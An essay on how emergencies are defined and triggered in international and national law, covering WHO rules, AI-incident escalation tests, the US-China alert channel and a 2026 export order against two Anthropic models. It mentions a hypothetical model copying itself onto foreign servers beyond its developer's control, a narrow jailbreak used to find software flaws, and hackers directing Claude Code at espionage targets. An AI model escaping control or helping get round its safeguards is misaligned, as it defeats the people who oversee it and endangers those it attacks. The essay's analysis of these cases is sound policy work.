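Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested the Annex 2 questions in *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?* They sent ten invented outbreaks to the officials responsible for notification in 193 countries, and 74% replied. A separate panel of experts judged the same cases. For the five events that the panel considered notifiable, the median share of officials who agreed was 82%. For the other five it was only 51%, about what chance would give. So the questions worked quite well for identifying notifiable events but poorly for excluding the rest. That fault is tolerable when the consequence is a report to the WHO, but it would be much worse if two yes answers closed a border or shut down a company.

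### A level above

In 2024 the WHO's member states added a second level, the "pandemic emergency", to the regulations. It has to be an international health emergency already, and a communicable disease has to be the cause. Four more conditions must all hold:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding those states' capacity to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
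3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving all of government and society.

The amendments took effect in September 2025. They fill a gap, because the word "pandemic" had no legal meaning under the regulations when Tedros used it for COVID-19 in March 2020. They are also stricter in form, since all the conditions must hold, whereas any two yes answers suffice under Annex 2. But "high risk", "widely" and "substantial" are no more exact than the words in the older definition. The new level is also above the existing one, although the COVID-19 committee had wanted one below it. The United States rejected the amendments, partly because it found their language "vague and broad".

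### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed something similar for crises of every kind. He wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in response to a "complex global shock". Each platform would be temporary. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others and press them for commitments, but it could not order a state to do anything.

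Guterres described a complex global shock as an event with severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of the world's population and secondary effects across several sectors. His examples included pandemics, climate disasters, accidents with biological agents, a major event in outer space and large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The list ended with a catch-all for any unforeseen "black swan" event. The Secretary-General would decide whether an event was large, severe and far-reaching enough to qualify, after consulting the affected states and the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

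Several governments objected to this standing authority more than to the idea of a coordinated response. They worried that the Secretary-General could convene a platform about a country's crisis without its consent, and that the platform would duplicate the work of the WHO and other bodies. They also asked who would decide that a shock had occurred, which matters more when the definition is looser. Guterres proposed that the Secretary-General decide.

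The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, defines complex global shocks in much the same terms, adding that armed conflicts do not by themselves qualify. But it drops the proposed power and gives the Secretary-General no new authority. It only requests that he consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. Governments could agree quite easily on a vague definition once it activated almost no powers.

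The definition would also miss some AI dangers, because it covers only events that already have severe consequences, whereas a health emergency need only pose a risk. A model that had copied itself onto servers in forty countries and done nothing else would not yet count as a complex global shock.

### AI emergencies on the health model

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the legal scholar Jon Truby cites the health regulations as a precedent and proposes a similar definition. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that is caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe cross-border harm, and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". He also proposes agreed triggers, a severity scale and a global coordinator within the UN. Possible measures include slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

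The clause on capacity makes Truby's test harder to meet than the WHO's. A health emergency need only have the potential to require a coordinated response, but Truby's emergency must already exceed a country's capacity to handle it. It is unclear which country he means. If an AI-driven attack shut down a small state's hospitals, that state could not cope, but the United States might have managed the same attack alone.

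Truby's best idea is to include events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved. He notes that an AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that officials may never get proof. Health law similarly requires countries to assess outbreaks of unknown cause. But so much software now includes AI that officials could suspect it in almost any large failure. Truby relies on the later triggers to separate credible suspicions from the rest.

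The opposite choice appears in an escalation test by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They selected eight criteria from an initial 27 candidates, drawing on rules for health, finance, aviation and nuclear accidents, and arranged them as a sequence:

1. AI was a causal factor, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No existing rule excludes the incident, as many exclude military AI.
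3. The incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of the developer's control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even before harm occurs.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. Harm of a recognised type has reached the fourth or fifth level of a severity scale.
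6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness present elsewhere.

The third criterion is based on the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Depending on the answers, officials escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert to share information, or discard it.

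The researchers applied this sequence to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was dropped at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Under Truby's definition, that uncertainty would not have been a reason to stop. Because terrorists don't disclose how they use AI, starting with a strict causal test will tend to exclude the cases in which officials most need to act early.

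The sequence worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, and less well for slow, diffuse harm. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Neither case reached the fourth level of severity in any single category, because the scale did not adequately measure distress, dependence or lost dignity. It also had no way to combine moderate scores across categories. Yet the results list both cases as escalated at the severity step, on the grounds that many small harms together were severe, so the assessors apparently relied on judgement beyond the written scale.

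Gomez and colleagues trace such problems to missing definitions. Regulators and databases disagree about whether a near miss is an incident. Existing rules mostly treat each incident separately and have no agreed way to count the damage from many small ones. Developers also use categories that don't match, so OpenAI's figure for users at risk of a mental health crisis can't be added to Anthropic's figure for conversations that might leave users "disempowered". Anyone setting a threshold needs shared categories, as well as data from the developers to tell whether an incident has crossed it.

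Constant harm raises another difficulty. If chatbots harm some users in every country every week, the criteria for cross-border spread are permanently met, and officials must either declare an endless emergency or ignore the harm. The researchers suggest reacting to abnormal changes in the rate of harm. This resembles the Annex 2 question of whether an event is "unusual or unexpected". Health officials can answer that question because they have decades of figures on how much disease to expect, but no such baseline exists yet for AI.

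Gomez and colleagues applied their own test to ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Nobody has yet given the same AI cases to officials in many countries and measured how often they agree, as Haustein and colleagues did for Annex 2.

China already has part of such a system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what to do in the prevention, monitoring, response and recovery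 phases.

The guidelines' four levels give Chinese officials the intermediate options that the COVID-19 committee lacked. The guidelines also fit into an emergency system that the government has used for floods and epidemics for two decades, so it does not need a new chain of command. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing measures mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to prepare for catastrophes too, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction or one that evades human control.

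### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials five days before President Xi Jinping of China finished a state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The White House referred to a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents". The White House uses its term to mean AI, but read literally, it could exclude every existing system.

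Neither text defines an incident. Arab48 reported that the White House document also did not specify which agencies would run the channel. It also reported that Bessent had earlier mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks the two sides had discussed. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other to "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify what would follow an alert.

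Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different triggers for the channel in mind. The consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion at Hugging Face that July would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website would also fail Triolo's test, because Australia is not one of the two countries.

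Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation. This limits armies but does not address when to use the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief account from a minor outlet, adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. United Daily News reported that the next round of official talks was set for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a threshold by early December.

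A vague trigger matters less here than in Truby's plan, because it leads only to a message. But the channel lacks a safeguard that the health regulations have. The WHO can act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them, so a country that hides an outbreak may still be questioned about it. Under the US-China arrangement, as far as the two sides have described it, each government decides alone whether its own incident is serious. Both have reasons to stay silent, because an alert would reveal what their companies' models can do. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. A neutral body like the WHO could decide instead, but Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he would not allow any global regulation of AI.

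### One incident under the four questions

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations in several countries. The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and closed the hackers' accounts.

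Suppose that a treaty on AI emergencies had copied Annex 2, and an American official had to decide whether to notify an international body.

*Is the impact serious?* Nobody was hurt, and most of the attacks failed. The answer is no if the official counts the harm done, but yes if she counts what the same method could do to a chemical plant. Annex 2 allows health officials to consider potential impact, but they have a fair idea of what an unchecked measles outbreak does, while she has much less evidence about what this kind of attack could do.

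*Is the event unusual or unexpected?* Governments spy on each other constantly, so the campaign was unusual only in how much of it the AI carried out, and some security researchers doubted Anthropic's estimate of that share. The answer also depends on how many such campaigns came before. By the tenth, the official would have to answer no, even if each one had been more damaging than the last.

*Is there a significant risk of international spread?* An infection passes from one person to the next, whereas these hackers chose their targets individually. The attack was international from its first day, but it was not spreading. The technique could spread to other groups, and a drafter would have to decide whether that counts. The comparison with disease is much closer for a model that copies itself between computers.

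*Is there a significant risk of restrictions on trade in AI?* The health regulations include a version of this question because governments often react to an outbreak with travel and trade bans, which the regulations are meant to limit to what is necessary. The United States already restricted chip sales to China, and Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services. New restrictions were likely even without the incident, so the official could hardly tell which ones it had caused.

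A cautious official could therefore answer yes to all four questions and a sceptical one no to all four, without either getting the facts wrong. Requiring only two yeses would favour notification, as it did in the Haustein study. This campaign was also one of the ten incidents Gomez and colleagues included, and it led to immediate escalation under their third criterion. It isn't obvious why, because Anthropic never lost control of the model, nobody stole its weights, and the hackers were after information, not weapons.

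Using the channel between Washington and Beijing would create another problem for the official. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about its own models. Because Claude is an American model, she would be reporting the incident to the Chinese government, which Anthropic had blamed for it.

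## National emergency powers that do not define the danger

The WHO's director-general can only recommend action, and the Security Council has to work through governments. A national government can give orders directly to companies on its territory, and most of the leading AI companies are American. American and British emergency law therefore matters a good deal for AI, although legislators wrote nearly all of it with wars, sanctions, floods and epidemics in mind.

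Suppose a model built in California has copied itself onto servers in several countries. It has not damaged anything yet, but its developer cannot find all the copies. The US president and the British prime minister both want to act, and their lawyers look for a statute whose conditions are met.

### Declaring an emergency without a test

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 allows the president to declare a national emergency but does not define one. An earlier version of the bill required the president to find that a declaration was essential to the safety or well-being of the country. A Senate committee deleted this test because its wording was so broad that a president might have read it as a grant of new authority. The senators hoped the deletion would restrain the president, whereas the drafters of the UN Charter had left out a definition to keep the Security Council free to act.

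The president alone decides whether a national emergency exists. He signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. He must also name the statutes he means to use, because a declaration only makes available powers that Congress has placed in other laws. There are well over a hundred of these powers, including calling up military reservists and redirecting money meant for military buildings.

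In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. He told reporters that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington refused to decide whether there was an emergency, which he considered a political question. The same year, an appeals court in San Francisco ruled part of the construction unlawful because a border wall was not the kind of military project the spending statute covered. American judges have usually checked whether an order falls within the statute the president named, but let him decide whether there is an emergency.

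### An "unusual and extraordinary threat"

After declaring a national emergency, presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), a Congressional Research Service legal briefing, quotes the condition for using it: the president may act on "any unusual and extraordinary threat" to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, if the threat has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".

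IEEPA does not define an unusual or extraordinary threat. Its requirement that the threat have a foreign source is clearer, and would be hard to meet in the case of the Californian model, because the danger began in an American company's data centre. Government lawyers could argue that copies now running on foreign servers are a foreign threat, wherever they came from. Their case would be much easier against a foreign group that misused an American model. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors renewed it, so a campaign like the one Anthropic reported in November 2025 might not need a new declaration. IEEPA is therefore better suited to misuse by foreigners than to a loss of control in an American laboratory.

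Once the trigger is met, the president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a long list of dealings with property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Several American AI companies have foreign shareholders, and the Treasury reads "interest" broadly, so a president could try to apply these powers to their models. But Congress exempted "informational materials" such as films and publications. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of Trump's ban on the video app TikTok. An AI company would probably argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers.

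### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies largely over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over the trade deficit, then taxed imports from almost every trading partner. His lawyers claimed no court could review the declarations. One could dispute whether the trade deficit was an "unusual" threat, as IEEPA requires, because the United States has imported more goods than it has exported every year since the 1970s.

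In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs. The majority held that authority to "regulate" importation does not include authority to tax it. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do, and none of them concerns raising revenue. The same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. The majority did not decide whether the drugs or the deficit amounted to an unusual and extraordinary threat.

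A lower court, the Court of International Trade, had come closer to that question in May 2025. It held that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" the emergency, as IEEPA requires, because they only put pressure on foreign governments to stop the smugglers. The ruling concerned the link between the determination and the measure, and the higher courts left that point open when they decided the case on other grounds.

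Chief Justice John Roberts did discuss the trigger, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service. He objected that, on the government's view, a declaration alone would "unlock that extraordinary power", and Congress could take the power back only with a veto-proof majority. The government wanted judges to read emergency statutes generously because such statutes exist to deal with the unforeseen. Roberts answered by quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Under the major questions doctrine, he would require Congress to clearly authorize any power of great economic or political significance, even in an emergency. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the words of the statute in the ordinary way.

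The decision takes little power over AI away from the president. He could not use IEEPA to tax foreigners' use of American models. But the Supreme Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary examples of what the statute allows, and an order barring foreign customers from a model resembles those much more than it resembles a tariff. His authority to shut down a leading model for everyone is more doubtful. A company could argue that such a large step needs clear authorization, though it is uncertain whether a majority of the justices would apply Roberts's doctrine to it.

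### A definition by kinds of damage

British law does define an emergency. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, it is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or a part of it, or else war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves or may cause loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to listed services. These are communications, transport, health care, and supplies of money, food, water, energy and fuel. The definition has no catch-all clause, although a minister can add to the list of services with Parliament's approval.

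The Act defines an emergency by its effects, so it can apply to AI without mentioning AI. If copies of the Californian model shut down British hospitals, the definition would plainly cover the case. Before the copies have done anything, whether it applies depends on the meaning of "threatens", "may cause" and "serious", none of which the Act defines. The Act's list of harms also omits some that AI could cause, such as mass unemployment and the manipulation of an election. If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the theft might not qualify either, because damage to security counts only when it comes from war or terrorism.

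An emergency alone does not unlock the powers. The government must be satisfied of four things:

1. The emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New provisions are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.
4. Existing legislation would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

These conditions are hard to meet. Ministers did not use the Act even for COVID-19. They relied instead on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed within a week.

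The monarch makes emergency regulations on the advice of ministers, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property and banning particular activities. Ministers could therefore order a British data centre to disconnect the model and a company to hand over its records. They must keep the measures in proportion to the emergency and begin the regulations by stating what the emergency is. An American president must likewise publish a proclamation, but he doesn't have to find that existing law is inadequate.

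British courts can quash emergency regulations, but they would probably look harder at the measures than at the emergency. The best guide is a human rights case from December 2004. The government was holding foreign terrorist suspects without trial, arguing that a public emergency threatened the life of the nation. Of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, only Lord Hoffmann rejected that claim. Yet eight of the nine found the detention unlawful, mainly because it was disproportionate and did not apply to equally dangerous British suspects. American judges took a similar approach to the border wall and the tariffs.

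Surprisingly, given such a broad statute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre also found that current safeguards depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies and are "imperfect and fragile". It recommended that a future AI bill give the government emergency powers to obtain information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

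The likely explanation is that the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers broad powers, but only once an emergency is at least imminent. Without a right to information, they may not find out in time. They would then have to write rules very quickly for a technology they have hardly regulated. The centre's proposals would let officials learn about a danger earlier and have orders prepared in advance. Whittaker reports that the centre drew on Britain's approach to biological security, which covers anticipation, prevention and preparation as well as response. Neither the Act nor the proposals would give ministers much control over the copies in other countries, or over the Californian developer if it had no staff or computers in Britain.

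### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed online.

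Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent the letter using national security export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind and said a US official had confirmed the order.

A few days into the dispute, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Anthropic, the private letter also gave no specific details of the national security concern. The reported reason is therefore Anthropic's understanding of what officials thought. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks, in this case finding weaknesses in software.

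Anthropic disputed the importance of this discovery. In the demonstration it had watched, someone essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them without a jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which obtain some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous capabilities. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

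Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

This argument is strong if Anthropic described the evidence correctly, but the company had an interest in making the finding look small. Officials may have had secret evidence, or may have feared that somebody would soon turn a narrow method into a universal one. They had a good reason not to publish instructions for a jailbreak, but they could still have named the kind of harm they feared and the statute they were using. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear,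 and grounded in technical facts".

### The probable legal basis

Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority, because media reports named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the author of the order. The Act is his department's main power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It is permanent law, so using it does not require declaring an emergency. But when an earlier export statute lapsed in 2001, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the controls in force, and they relied on that emergency authority until 2018.

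Under the Act's regulations, Commerce can single out one company by means of an "is informed" letter:

1. Officials find an unacceptable risk that somebody will use an item in, or divert it to, an activity such as the development of weapons of mass destruction.
2. They write to the exporter, informing it that it now needs a licence. They need not hold a hearing or publish the letter.
3. From then on, the company breaks the law if it exports the item without a licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.
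4. The company can apply for a licence or try to persuade the department to withdraw the letter.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world. The order was also a sharp change for the administration, which had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind its predecessor's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

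The wording of the withdrawal supports this account of the law. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of "diversion risks" and saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports of the models. These are terms of export control law, which makes the general legal basis fairly certain, but they do not identify the provision he used.

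The provision on weapons of mass destruction would fit the reported reason badly, because finding flaws in software has no obvious connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is also debatable whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreign customer sends questions to a model and receives answers, while the trained parameters stay on the server. Commerce had long advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not normally an export of that software.

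Anthropic could have tried to raise these points in court, but Congress has exempted decisions under the Act from the usual judicial review of government agencies. The company would have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. Officials can use the power when they find an "unacceptable risk", but that term is undefined, and a court has even less to examine when officials keep their finding secret.

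### How the order ended

Lutnick began to relax the order on 26 June. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes from Bloomberg News, he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks and that their efforts had "yielded significant progress". Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that he had cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 pre-approved American organisations. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed to a wider release.

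On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted eighteen days. Anthropic started restoring access on 1 July.

It is less clear what had changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intend, but Lutnick may have meant something looser. His letter referred to the diversion risks "now" presented by the models, which suggests he thought the risks had fallen since 12 June. That could be because of new safeguards, better evidence about the jailbreak, or a change of mind about how much the jailbreak mattered.

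Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5, the subject of the reported jailbreak, was still offline, even though Mythos 5 was the more powerful of the two for cybersecurity work. This is weak evidence that officials were worried about who could use the models at least as much as about what the models could do. If so, Anthropic could not have determined from a test of capability alone whether it needed a licence.

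Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nothing published proves that suspicion. Just Security recommended that Commerce end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other companies' models had the same weakness. Commerce appears to have given no such guidance with the withdrawal, so another company could learn from the episode that a jailbreak might lead to an order, but not how serious it would have to be.

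### What a declaration on AI would unlock

On 2 December, Senator Sanders gave many reasons for calling AI a national emergency, including jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy and human extinction. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he also pointed to recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and to a multi-day outage in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%.

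The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reported that Sanders had called on Trump to act. But in the prepared remarks from his office, which Gioino quotes, Sanders demands "immediate and bold action from Congress". Sanders did say "Mr. President" during the speech, but senators use that title for whoever is presiding over the Senate.

Suppose Trump nevertheless agreed with Sanders and signed a proclamation. The National Emergencies Act would allow this, because a president can cite any or all of Sanders's reasons without meeting a test. But Trump would also have to name the statutes he meant to use, and no existing emergency statute clearly allows a president to forbid a company from training a model. IEEPA would fit badly, since Sanders is mainly worried about American companies. Calling up reservists would not stop the training. The Communications Act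 of 1934 allows the president to close radio stations in a national emergency, but to take control of wired networks only in a war or under the threat of one.

Declaring an emergency would not by itself give the president missing legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Jackson's remark about kindling emergencies comes from his opinion in that case.

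A proclamation would still attract attention, as a WHO declaration does, and might make agencies readier to use the powers they already have. But a general pause would require new legislation. Sen. Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also create a power specifically for AI. Gioino reports that Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, and that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

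In June, the Commerce Department took two leading models offline in one evening by sending a letter, without an emergency declaration. If Trump came to share Sanders's fears, another such letter would affect a company faster than a proclamation would. But it would be a poor substitute for a pause. The June letter restricted only foreigners' access, so Anthropic could keep training its models with American staff.

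## Determinations that last until someone revokes them

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after eighteen days because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, decided to withdraw it. No published account mentions a set end date for the order. If Anthropic had taken longer to satisfy him, or if he had turned to other business, it could have lasted for years.

A standing determination is a finding of danger that stays in force until someone revokes it. Suppose the by-law on bridges had no thirty-day limit. Once the engineer signed her finding, the bridge would remain "unsafe" in law until she or a successor revoked the finding, even if workmen had replaced the cracked girder long ago.

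A standing determination differs from a measure with no end date, although the two often go together. In 2014 the WHO's director-general found that the spread of polio was an international emergency. That finding has no expiry date, but the recommendations based on it lapse every three months. A permanent law differs from both because a legislature passes it for ordinary times and nobody has to find a danger before using it. The United States blurred this distinction between 2001 and 2018, when export controls that hardly anyone regarded as temporary depended on a declared emergency.

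How long an emergency lasts depends less on its definition than on who must act to end it, and how many votes they need.

### The reverse veto

The Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraqi troops left Kuwait early the next year, but the Council kept the embargo. In resolution 687 it promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles.

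By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, which had impoverished ordinary Iraqis. The United States refused, and its power to block any change kept the sanctions in place, according to *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015). In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

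The legal scholar David Caron concluded in a 1993 article, "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council", that a Council measure without an end date continues until the Council votes to stop it. Any permanent member can block the measure's ending, a power Caron called the reverse veto.

Suppose the Council has ordered every state to disconnect a Chinese company's AI model because copies of it attacked hospitals. Within a year the company has fixed the fault. Fourteen of the Council's fifteen members want to lift the order, but the United States, whose companies compete with the Chinese one, does not.

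If the order has no end date, the other fourteen members must propose a resolution to end it. The United States can block that resolution by voting against it, even if all fourteen vote in favor, five more than required, so the order lasts as long as the United States wants.

If the order has a twelve-month sunset clause, it lapses after a year unless the Council renews it, so the other fourteen members only have to wait. Renewal needs nine votes, and the United States has one. The United States could veto a resolution to lift the order early, but it can't veto the lapse, because no resolution is needed for the order to expire.

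Now suppose the fault is as bad as ever, and fourteen members want to keep the order while China alone wants to end it. The order stays in force if it has no end date, but if it has a sunset clause, China vetoes the renewal and the model comes back online. A sunset clause therefore shifts power from a permanent member that wants to keep a measure to one that wants to end it.

As a remedy, Caron proposed letting each resolution set its own voting rule for termination, with a large majority of the Council and no veto. If ending the order took twelve votes, it would end in the first case and survive in the second, which is the sensible result in both. But the permanent members would have to vote for a rule that weakens them, and they have shown little interest in doing so.

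Galbraith points out that the reverse veto also makes members hesitate to pass a resolution. China would have good reason to block the order against its company's model if the United States could make it permanent, but might abstain if the order were sure to end in a year.

### The Iran snapback

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in exchange for relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. The negotiators got round this by reversing what would happen if the Council failed to agree. Under resolution 2231, the "snapback" works in three steps:

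1. Any state that is party to the agreement may notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has thirty days to pass a resolution that continues the relief.
3. If it does not pass one, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto the resolution continuing the relief. Russia and China accepted this arrangement when the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Galbraith thought the clause was barely lawful, because a single state could activate it based on its own belief.

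The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear agreement two years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties to the agreement, gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short of passing, so it failed without a veto. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months, again with four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

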